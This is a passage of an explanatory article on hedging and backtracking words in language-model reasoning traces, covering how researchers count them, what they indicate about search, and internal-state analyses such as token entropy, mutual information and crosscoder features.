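# Epistemic markers in reasoning traces as a measure of search: what hedging and backtracking words indicate

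## What epistemic markers are and why they are read as signs of search

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. The model writes it one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text. OpenAI's o1 drew attention to this class of models in 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1's traces. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first highly capable model whose traces anyone could read.

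In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) inspected R1's traces by hand and found that they follow a regular order. The model restates the problem, works to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer in one or more further cycles, and then gives a final answer. These further cycles often open with words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

Epistemic markers are words or short phrases in a reasoning trace that express doubt, reconsideration or an alternative. A marker that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "might", is also called a hedge. The following invented trace contains three markers and addresses the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 30 are divisible by 2 or by 3.

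> I need to count the numbers from 1 to 30 that are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 15 multiples of 2 and 10 multiples of 3, so perhaps the answer is 25. Wait, 6 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice. There are 5 multiples of 6, so the count is 25 − 5 = 20. Alternatively, I can count the numbers divisible by neither: 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29. There are 10 of them, and 30 − 10 = 20. The answer is 20.

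The marker count of this trace is three ("perhaps", "wait", "alternatively"). Marker density is the count divided by the length of the trace, usually given per 1,000 tokens. Many researchers take a high count or density as a sign of search, which means generating several candidate answers or approaches, testing them and abandoning some. The invented trace contains search, because it gives 25 as a candidate, identifies a fault, and returns to the step where 15 and 10 were added. That return is backtracking, an event in the reasoning. A program can count the word "wait", but the word and the event need not occur together.

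### Three senses of exploration

Researchers often write "exploration" where they mean search, and they apply the word to at least three different quantities.

One sense of exploration is trying several candidates within a single trace. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish this in-context search from external search, in which a separate procedure samples many responses or scores partial ones. They look for in-context search in behaviours that depart from linear reasoning, mainly backtracking and checking intermediate results. Markers relate most directly to this kind of exploration because they occur inside the trace.

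Exploration can also mean diversity across separately sampled responses to the same problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@8 to indicate how well a model explores before training, reasoning that training by reward cannot reinforce a correct response the model never produces. But pass@k depends heavily on accuracy. If each response is independently correct with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that always uses the same strategy, and executes it correctly in three attempts out of ten, has a pass@8 of about 94 percent. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same reservation about pass@32 and count distinct strategies separately.

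The remaining sense concerns the next token. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible continuations: H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two tokens gives 1 bit, and a split of 99 to 1 gives about 0.08 bits. An even split between "so" and "therefore" also gives 1 bit, although the choice doesn't affect the solution. Fu and colleagues point out that a model can keep its token entropy high by varying locally plausible words that don't help it reach a correct answer, since correctness is a property of the whole response. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) makes the related point that token-level measures cannot show whether two differently worded responses carry out the same idea.

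Diversity across samples and search within a single trace can move in opposite directions. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers. For mathematics, it merged about 20,000 correct responses to 235 competition problems into trees that fork where responses differ in idea, not merely in wording. After reinforcement learning, the models had stronger preferences between the branches at a fork and produced fewer distinct branches from the same number of samples. Yet they improved at one part of search within a trace, backtracking better in mazes and recovering better from distracting steps in mathematics. A marker count from single traces would therefore be weak evidence about diversity across samples, even if it measured search within each trace perfectly.

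### From hedging in speech to the "aha moment"

A hedge lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim. Linguists group hedges with other expressions people use to comment on what they are saying rather than on its subject. "Wait" and "alternatively" have a similar function in a reasoning trace. But even among people, a hedge doesn't always indicate doubt. A reviewer who writes that an author "might perhaps reconsider" the main argument may have no doubt and be hedging out of courtesy.

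People read such words as evidence of a model's search mainly because of the "aha moment" that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, a program checked the final answers and the format, and training raised the probability of the responses that scored above the average for that question. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its responses grew steadily longer.

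While solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of a DeepSeek model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a model learning to rethink, and connected it with a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training. But in the trace they printed, the model restarts by squaring both sides, as it did the first time, and the trace ends before it reaches a new answer. The trace therefore shows a return to an earlier point, but not a new approach or a better result.

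DeepSeek counted ten reflective words chosen by three human experts, and their total rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy jumped. The spikes in "wait" came close to that change, so the counts alone cannot show whether the model had learned a new form of reflection or used the word more because its responses were longer.

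Other groups soon adopted the method. *SRPO* (2025), a report on another large training run, classed responses containing phrases expressing rechecking or correction as "aha responses" and took the growing frequency of these responses to show that the model develops self-verification. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) still treats "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" as signals of backtracking, re-evaluation or a change of strategy.

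Some early findings also cast doubt on reading these words as signs of search. In March 2025 Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. They found "aha" and "wait" in its responses before any reinforcement learning, so that training cannot be where the words came from. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes the opposite case, a replication of the R1 training in which the model came to correct itself in complex ways without adopting the "Wait, wait" phrasing.

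### Four links between a word and a better answer

To get from a marker to useful search, a reader of traces has to make four assumptions:

1. The word expresses doubt about the reasoning so far.
2. The doubt reflects the model's internal state.
3. The doubt leads to a different candidate or approach.
4. The change improves the answer.

The claim that a marker indicates search depends on only the first three links. Inferring that a model with more markers reasons better also requires the fourth. If each link held four times in five when the earlier ones did, all four would hold for about 41 percent of markers.

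In the invented trace, "perhaps" expresses doubt about 25, and "wait" expresses stronger doubt about the same number. "Alternatively" introduces a second method when nothing is wrong with the first, so the approach changes without any expression of doubt. Counting this marker as a sign of search would be correct, but not for the usual reason, which is that markers express doubt.

Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the doubt reflects the model's state. Researchers investigate this with forced answering, in which they cut a trace short and make the model answer at once. They also train probes, small classifiers that read information such as the coming answer from the model's internal activations. Suppose someone cuts the invented trace just before "wait" and forces an answer many times. If the answers divide between 25 and 20, the model was undecided and the word fits its state.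 If they are all 20, the model had settled on the correction before any doubt appeared in the trace. Both cases can produce the same trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared the text before and after a model settles its answer, and found "wait" and "but" among the most frequent sentence-opening markers in both parts.

In the invented example, "wait" leads to a new candidate, but it could instead have introduced a check of the existing one: "Wait, let me check. 15 plus 10 is 25. Yes." Marjanović and colleagues give a real example from R1. The problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. R1 reaches 3 almost immediately, then rereads the wording after each of "wait", "hold on" and "alternatively", and gets 3 again each time. They call this repeated return to earlier reasoning "rumination".

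Another of their traces contains real changes of approach and shows why the last link needs to be tested separately. The problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. After "Alternatively", it tries a new method, fixing one person's seat, and gets 240. A later cycle gives 480. These markers coincide with search by any reasonable definition, but the new answers are wrong. In the invented trace, the change from 25 to 20 improves the answer, while the second method leaves it unchanged and only gives more reason to trust it.

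A model can also search without using any markers, in which case counting markers underestimates how much it searches. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At first the model commented on each attempt, noting for instance that a product was too high. Later in training it still searched, but it left out the comments and wrote down one attempt after another until one worked.

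### Three readings of the markers

The evidence on these links supports, in different places, three accounts of what the markers are.

On one account, epistemic markers help a model reason. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's internal estimate of its own reliability cannot guide later steps until it appears in the text, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. They call putting such doubt into words epistemic verbalization, and they treat particular words such as "wait" as surface forms of it. If they are right, a model that can no longer express doubt in any wording should lose accuracy on hard problems, while one that only replaces "wait" with another phrase should not.

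The markers may instead be a symptom of difficulty. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) count a change of strategy as an "aha" moment only if earlier versions of the model failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy, and if the current version succeeds more often when it changes strategy than it does overall. They detected changes of strategy, whether or not they met this standard, in about 6 percent of more than a million traces from Qwen and Llama models, typically alongside lower accuracy. They conclude that such shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". If the markers are also a symptom of difficulty, their count would rise on harder problems whether or not the model searched, and deleting them would not make the problem easier.

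The third account is that the markers are a learned style. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that models mostly learn it from training text that already contains reasoning traces. In 17 of 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models without the word, it stayed nearly absent, although accuracy across the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 points. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object more broadly to treating intermediate tokens as evidence of human-like thinking, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that traces can improve performance without meaning what readers take them to mean. If the markers are mainly a learned style, their density should depend on the training data, and two equally able models could use them at very different rates.

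Researchers disagree about what reflection does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites some work that found it prevents reasoning from collapsing and other work that found it superficial. Part of the disagreement may come from treating these accounts as incompatible, since a model can pick up a word from its training data and still use it in response to errors. Kou and colleagues tested this by planting an arithmetic error in partial solutions and having a version of the open model OLMo-3 continue them. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7 percent of the cases with an error and 25.4 percent of those without one. The word is therefore evidence of an error, but a single "wait" is a poor guide to whether there was one, because if one step in ten contained an error, about three-quarters of the "waits" would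 follow correct steps.

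## How the markers are counted

Most researchers count markers with a program that compares a trace with a fixed list of words. For a list T and a trace y, the marker count is

E(y) = Σ count(t, y), summed over every word t in T,

where count(t, y) is the number of times t occurs in y. If the trace is L(y) tokens long, its marker density per 1,000 tokens is

D(y) = 1,000 × E(y) / L(y).

A long trace can therefore combine a high count with a low density. Some researchers work with sentences instead:

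Hedge rate = sentences containing at least one hedge / all sentences

Opening rate = sentences that begin with a marker / all sentences

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, for example, looks only at markers that open a sentence.

The following invented trace shows how much the results of these measures can differ. A bag holds 3 red and 2 blue balls, and the task is to find the probability that two balls picked at random have the same colour.

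> The bag holds 3 red and 2 blue balls, and I draw two. All 10 pairs are equally likely. Three of the pairs are red, so the answer is 3/10. Wait, wait, maybe I missed the blue pair. That adds 1/10, which gives 4/10. I should check the total. The other 6 pairs are mixed, which makes 10. The answer is 2/5.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) count ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". These words occur five times in the trace, with "wait" appearing twice and "likely", "maybe" and "check" once each. The trace is about 100 tokens long, so the marker density is about 50 per 1,000 tokens. Only one of the eight sentences opens with a marker, an opening rate of 12.5 percent.

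Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) calculate the hedge rate in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* using a longer list, which they compiled from research on human hedging. The list contains "likely" and "should", so two of the eight sentences count and the rate is 25 percent. One of these is a statement about probability and the other is a routine check. The list contains neither "wait" nor "maybe", so it misses the fourth sentence, the only one in which the model doubts its answer.

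### Deriving a list from traces

The ten-word list adds "likely" to nine words that Kim and colleagues listed in their paper on epistemic verbalization. They began with mathematics traces from four reasoning models, two from the Qwen3 family and two that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They gave the traces to GPT-5 with instructions for classifying them. GPT-5 first picked out traces in which the model took a wrong path, recognised the error, changed course and reached the correct answer. In 782 of these traces, the model had changed course on suspicion alone, with no contradiction or failed test to prompt it. GPT-5 then extracted the one to five words that expressed each suspicion.

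"Wait" appeared in 73.0 percent of these cases, "maybe" in 32.9 percent, "actually" in 12.4 percent and "alternatively" in only 1.2 percent. The figures for the nine words add up to more than 100 percent because a phrase such as "wait, maybe" counts towards both words. The sample excludes traces with a wrong final answer, so it favours words that accompany successful corrections. A word that models use mainly for unproductive doubt could easily be missing.

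Kim and colleagues checked the ten-word list on a broader sample of 9,600 traces, in which eight models from four families each solved 600 mathematics problems twice. This time GPT-5 copied out every passage that expressed doubt, whether or not the doubt led to anything, and named a trigger of one to three words for each. It found about 99,000 passages, or roughly ten per trace. For each family, the table gives the most frequent triggers, as shares of that family's top fifteen, and the share of those fifteen that the ten words cover.

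| Model family | Most frequent triggers | Covered by the ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | "maybe" 37.9%, "let me check" 12.3%, "wait" 12.1% | 80% |
| QwQ | "maybe" 34.3%, "hmm" 16.0%, "wait" 12.3% | 85% |
| DeepSeek | "maybe" 23.5%, "hmm" 19.5%, "I think" 13.0% | 75% |
| OLMo | "perhaps" 31.4%, "maybe" 19.9%, "wait" 18.4% | 93% |

The shares for each family add up to about 100 percent within the top fifteen triggers, so the range of 75 to 93 percent leaves out passages with rarer triggers. The list probably captures a smaller share of all doubt, but nobody has measured how much smaller. The most frequent trigger missing from the list is "I think".

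Comparisons between model families also depend on which markers are counted. "Perhaps" is the top trigger in OLMo but accounts for only 3.0 percent of the top triggers in Qwen3, so a study that counted only "perhaps" would rank the two families very differently from one that counted only "maybe". Even the full list covers some families better than others. With the coverage shown in the table, an OLMo model's count would be about a quarter higher than a DeepSeek model's if both expressed doubt equally often.

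The two derivations also give "wait" very different weights, 73 percent in the first and 11 to 18 percent in the second. This is partly because the first covered only doubts that led to a correction, and partly because the second allowed only one short trigger per passage, so GPT-5 could assign "Wait, maybe I missed the blue pair" to "maybe".

E(y) is a plain count, so it gives "alternatively" the same weight as "maybe", even though GPT-5 apparently did not classify most uses of "alternatively" as doubt. In a token count elsewhere in the self-distillation paper, "alternatively" occurs about 3,650 times and "hmm" about 1,430 times. Yet "hmm" is among the four leading triggers of doubt in three model families, while "alternatively" makes the top fifteen only in OLMo, where it ranks last.

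### Lists made for other purposes

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues took their list of hedges from research on human language. It contains modal verbs ("might", "could", "should", "would"), adverbs ("possibly", "often", "quite", "essentially") and phrases such as "it seems that". They applied it to DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a median hedge rate of about 10 percent on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and about 20 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions from many fields. These rates probably include much ordinary mathematical prose, since a sentence such as "the angles should add up to 180 degrees" counts as hedged. They also leave out "maybe", the leading trigger of doubt in three of the four families in the table.

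*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) uses a list of "anthropomorphic" markers chosen without regard to meaning. The list follows a rule from *Understanding Aha Moments*, which selects words that often open reflective sentences and are more frequent in reflective responses than in others. It contains 31 different words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" but also "I", "we", "let", "using", "good" and "test". The list gives a count of six on the invented trace, and three of the six are "I". Yu and colleagues made the list to block these words, and a broad list has advantages for that purpose, but counting them would mostly measure how conversational the writing is.

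A chemistry study from October 2026 takes more precautions. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained models to predict the products of chemical reactions and counted phrases of three main kinds:

- Reversal, such as "wait", "hold on", "oops" and "I made a mistake".
- Revision, such as "instead", "rather than", "let me reconsider" and "going back".
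- Branching, such as "alternatively", "another possibility" and "on the other hand".

The researchers froze the list of markers before running any of the experiments meant to change the model's behaviour, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. They say they have not checked the list against hand labels, and they use it only to compare conditions. This caution is justified because "rather than" and "instead of" are common in plain chemical description, for instance when a reagent attacks one atom rather than another.

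"Wait" made up 87 percent of the reversal matches, so Aneesh and colleagues also calculated every rate without it. Excluding it reduced the density for Qwen3-8B before training by nearly half, from 11.9 to 6.2 phrases per 1,000 tokens. They count phrases only in the trace but divide by the length of the whole output, so a longer final answer lowers the density even when the trace is the same.

Another reported measure is the share of traces that contain at least one listed phrase. For Qwen3-8B, it fell by a factor of eight in the first stage of training, from 100 percent to 12.6 percent. Density fell by a factor of 44 over the same stage, from 11.9 to 0.27. The share is much less sensitive when markers are common, because a trace with one "wait" counts the same as a trace with fifty.

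### Counting with a judge model

A judge model can take the context of a word into account. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, use one to study abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that best fits a set of observations. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, counts several behaviours separately:

- A hedge is any word or phrase that qualifies a claim, and every occurrence counts.
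- A branch is the exploration of explanations that differ in cause, agent or interpretation. Rewording an explanation or listing the options in the question doesn't count.
- A backtrack is a point where the model identifies an error and changes direction. A plain "however" doesn't count.
- An elimination is the rejection of an alternative for a stated reason. "Option B is incorrect" on its own doesn't count.

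For each occurrence, the judge must return a quotation and an explanation, and a program counts the entries. Readers can therefore check any figure against the quoted passages. Under these rules, the invented trace would probably have one hedge ("maybe") and one backtrack (the return to the blue pair), with no branches or eliminations. "Equally likely" would not count, because the instructions exclude objective statements about risk or statistics.

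Separate counts can reveal changes that a total would hide. Salimi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Backtracks rose from 0.69 to 0.93 per trace, while branches fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16. A single list that mixed "wait" with "alternatively" would not have shown that the model was correcting itself more often without considering more explanations. These figures are averages per trace and are not adjusted for length, although the paper describes the hedge measure as a density. A change in trace length could therefore explain some of the difference.

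Absolute figures for the same model also vary widely between studies. Salimi and colleagues' judge found 0.87 hedges per trace in the model before this training. Kim and colleagues, counting their ten words, found 182.5 markers per response on a set of hard mathematics problems. The tasks, prompts, definitions and counting methods differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither measures how much the model hedges in general.

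Judge models make errors too. Their instructions give "Hold on, let me re-read the problem" as an example of backtracking, although a model can reread a problem and change nothing. A judge that follows this example will sometimes count the phrase when the model hasn't backtracked, which is the error the judge was supposed to prevent. Salimi and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of circularity, since they used a judge model both to count the markers and to reward the reasoning during training, and they call for human evaluation. They kept hedges and backtracks out of the reward because a model could easily produce artificial ones.

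Kim and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used GPT-5.4 to test their word list. Both methods showed that one training method reduced expressions of doubt and another increased them. But the prompt named "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe" as examples of what to count, which accounts for some of the agreement. GPT-5.4 also counted only 21.4 expressions per response in the model before training, compared with 182.5 listed words. The two figures may come from different problems, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-5.4 had to give one count per response, and in a response of thousands of tokens it probably missed many expressions and merged others.

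### Where word counts go wrong

Many of the listed words have other uses. "Check" can introduce a planned step, "likely" is a common word in probability problems, and "actually" often only adds emphasis. These uses are more common in some subjects than in others, so marker counts can differ between probability and geometry problems even when the level of doubt is the same.

The counts also depend on how a program matches words. A program that searches for "likely" without checking word boundaries will also find it in "unlikely", and one that searches for "check" may or may not count "double-check". If a program counts tokens, it may need to look for several versions of the same word, because a model's vocabulary can contain different tokens for it depending on capital letters and spacing. Kim and colleagues list three for "wait". One occurred 15,000 times in their data and the other two occurred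 2,380 times combined, so a program that looked for only one of the less common tokens would miss most of the occurrences.

Repeated markers inflate the count. In the "aha moment" that DeepSeek published, "Wait, wait. Wait." adds three to the total for one interruption. Sentence-based rates reduce this effect, but they require a program to divide the trace into sentences, which is hard when the text contains formulas, decimal points and line breaks.

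Doubt can also appear without any listed word. GPT-5.4 picked out "I'm not entirely sure", which contains none of the ten listed words. When Kim and colleagues blocked their nine words during generation, the models sometimes wrote "hold on", "it's possible that" or "another way to see this" instead. A falling count may therefore mean that a model has changed its wording.

A falling count may also reflect a change in the text as a whole. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues calculated a frequency shift for every word w:

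Δ(w) = μ_trained(w) − μ_base(w),

where μ(w) is the average number of times w occurs per response. After self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution, the ten markers had each lost about 12 occurrences per response on average. The average shift over the whole vocabulary was close to zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that the training acts specifically on markers.

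The comparison doesn't establish that, because it uses absolute numbers and the markers were frequent to begin with. Suppose training halved the length of every response and kept the mix of words the same. A marker that had occurred 24 times would lose 12 occurrences, while a rare word that had occurred 0.2 times would lose 0.1. The marker would seem to have changed 120 times as much as the rare word, although both had fallen by half. Comparing proportional changes, or densities, would avoid this.

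All of these lists are in English. If a model reasons partly in Chinese, the Chinese passages add to the length of the trace but not to the marker count, so the marker density falls however much doubt the model expresses in them. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero mixed languages within its traces, so this can happen. Translating a list would only partly solve the problem, because the translated words would also have other uses and would need the same kind of check that GPT-5 performed for the English ones.

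### Which models researchers can measure

Counting markers requires the full trace, which many vendors don't provide. OpenAI has shown users summaries since o1, and Google and Anthropic began doing the same for their new reasoning models in 2025. A summary can't be used instead, because its wording comes from the summarising process. A summary of the invented trace might read "Counted the matching pairs and corrected for the blue one", which contains no markers even though the trace includes a correction.

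Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 because the complete traces of both were available, which made Claude 3.7 Sonnet an exception among commercial models. The marker counts published in 2026 by Kim, Salimi, Aneesh and their colleagues all come from open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves, recording every token. Most of the models in these studies are small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the results hold for the strongest systems.

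The chemistry study shows the divide as it stood in October 2026. Aneesh and colleagues compared the accuracy of Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight Kimi K3, but analysed the wording of traces only for Kimi K3 and the Qwen3 models. They took their training data from Kimi K3 partly because they could release its traces in full.

Even a complete trace may not show how a model usually writes. Only 10.6 percent of Kimi K3's traces in that study contained a phrase from the list, but Aneesh and colleagues had asked for concise traces with fixed headings and had shown the model the correct product before it began. They note that either condition could explain the lack of backtracking, and they did not test the two separately.

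## What happens inside a model before it writes a marker

With open-weight models, researchers can inspect the model's state just before it writes "wait", which counting the word can't show. They can read the activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, and the probabilities from which the model drew the word. They can also change the activations and see whether the model then writes something else.

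### Token entropy and forking tokens

Token entropy is the easiest of these quantities to obtain. If the next token can only be "so", "wait" or "the", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.16 bits. The model could write "wait" in either case. Entropy is therefore a property of the position rather than the word, and *ARES* (2025) points out that two identical tokens in one trace can have different entropies.

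Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in such software, 0.672 is slightly less than the entropy of an even split between two tokens. So at most positions the next token is nearly certain. They also ranked the more common tokens by average entropy. "Wait", "however" and "unless" were among the hundred highest, but so were "thus", "since", "suppose" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

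Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the model could have continued in different ways there. They tested how much these tokens matter by varying the sampling temperature, a setting that evens out the model's probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered. Lowering it only at forking tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere, and raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense. The experiment treated all forking tokens alike, so it cannot show whether "wait" matters more than "suppose".

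*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) defines a forking token as a word with high average entropy across its occurrences, and uses the number of such words in a trace as a confidence score. It lists the fifty words with the highest averages for the reasoning model Skywork-OR1-32B. "Perhaps" (1.23), "wait" (1.19) and "maybe" (1.16) are on the list, but "Are" (1.43), "outline" (1.38) and "Yeah" (1.36) rank above them. The list includes "wait" only in lower case, so the capitalised form that opens a sentence presumably has a lower average.

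Some of the evidence also depends on how researchers set the threshold for high entropy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) takes the top 5 percent of tokens by entropy in each trace and finds that the most frequent ones mark uncertainty and redirection. This rule labels some tokens as high-entropy in every trace, even one that the model wrote with confidence throughout. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found high entropy at "For", "Since", "Given" and "First" on simple arithmetic word problems, and interprets it as "cognitive hesitation". But a model could begin the same step with either "First" or "Given", so the high entropy may reflect only uncertainty about how to begin the sentence.

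Uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about the answer. An even split between "so" and "therefore" has an entropy of 1 bit but no effect on the solution. When the model states its final answer to the problem about the red and blue balls, it might assign "2" (for 2/5) a probability of 0.9 and "3" (for 3/10) a probability of 0.1. The entropy is only about 0.47 bits, yet this choice determines the answer. After an obvious slip, a model might also assign "wait" a probability of 0.98, so the entropy would be low at a point where the solution needed rechecking.

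### Where information about the answer peaks

Mutual information relates the model's state to the answer more directly. It is the amount by which knowing one quantity, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

If an answer is equally likely to be any of four numbers, its entropy is 2 bits. If the model's state narrows it to two equally likely numbers, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information between the state and the answer is 1 bit.

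Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated this quantity for six reasoning models on 100 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. They recorded the last layer's activations for each token the model wrote, then fed the correct answer to the same model and recorded the activations for that. Mutual information is hard to calculate for such long lists of numbers, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

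HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X C K_Y C) / (n − 1)²

Here K_X contains the similarity of every pair among n points in X, K_Y contains the same for Y, and C centres the values. The similarity of two points falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. HSIC is high when points that are close together in X also tend to be close together in Y, so it measures dependence, but not in bits. It also requires many points, but Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem without specifying which points they use.

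A token counts as a peak if its value exceeds Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the tokens in the trace fall. Between 0.5 and 4.8 percent of tokens were peaks, depending on the model. The word matched to each peak was the token to which the model gave the highest probability at that point. Frequent peak words in four of the six models were "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay".

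Qian and colleagues call these words "thinking tokens" and emphasise the reflective ones, such as "hmm" and "wait". But of the fifteen words left after they removed punctuation and other tokens with little meaning, only "hmm", "wait" and "maybe" are among the ten markers that Kim and colleagues count. The ranking uses raw frequencies, so a word such as "the" can rank high simply because it is common. The traces averaged 490 to 512 tokens, and exactly 512 for the largest model, which suggests that they were cut off at 512. If so, the peaks come from the openings of longer traces, where "okay" and "first" are expected and before much of the reconsideration happens.

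The peaks were less pronounced in the corresponding models without reasoning training, but the difference varied by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average peak was 3.4 interquartile ranges from the median before reasoning training and 4.5 after it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 2.55 and 2.60.

To connect the peaks with accuracy, Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of a wrong answer:

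P(error) ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σ I(y; h_j | h_1, …, h_(j−1))],

where y is the correct answer and h_j is the model's state at token j. The sum includes only the information that each state adds to the states before it. The peaks, however, measure each state by itself. If two states contain the same bit of information about the answer, both can appear as peaks, but the second adds nothing to the sum. A trace with more peaks therefore need not have a lower limit on its error. And even if the estimates are right, a peak at "wait" is not a sign of doubt, since it means that the model's state is unusually informative about the correct answer when the word comes up.

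### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model's internal state that produce the word "wait", which entropy and mutual information do not identify. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

The researchers first broke the activations down into features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as the end of an argument. To find the features, they trained a crosscoder on the activations after layer 15 of the distilled model and its base model. A crosscoder is a small network that reconstructs the activations of two models at once as a sum of a few directions from a shared dictionary. Here the dictionary had 32,768 features.

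They then measured how much each feature contributes to "wait". They cut 620 traces just before the first "wait" and added up the probabilities of all its spellings as the next token. A feature's score is the amount by which this total falls when the feature is set to zero:

score = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero).

If setting a feature to zero reduces the word's probability from 0.30 to 0.22, the feature scores +0.08. If the probability rises to 0.35, the feature scores −0.05, because it was making the word less likely. Testing every feature separately would have required tens of thousands of runs for each trace, so Troitskii and colleagues estimated the scores from the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in every direction at once. They kept the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

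The features that raise the probability of "wait" were most active on the words "wait" and "But", mainly in passages with backtracking. The features that lower it were more varied. Some were active where the model restarted its reasoning and others where it finished, including one that responds to the full stop at the end of a chain of reasoning. Features that the crosscoder found only in the reasoning model were more common among those that lower the probability than among those that raise it, although Troitskii and colleagues warn that this classification is unreliable. Reasoning training may therefore teach a model when to leave out "wait" as well as when to write it.

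To see what the features do, Troitskii and colleagues added each one to the activations at ten strengths, five of them negative, and let the model write up to 200 more tokens. This is called steering. They used a single trace in which the model is looking for three prime numbers that add up to 100 and has already found 2, 19 and 79. Without steering, the model continues with "Wait", checks whether there could be a solution without 2, and concludes that there isn't one. The paper prints continuations for four features, each with a different effect:

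- One makes the model return to the original problem and start again.
- One makes it "recall" irrelevant and partly invented knowledge, including something called "Goldlerian Numbers".
- One makes it repeat that it doesn't know which primes or how many it needs.
- One makes it wrap up and answer when added, and check again for other solutions when subtracted.

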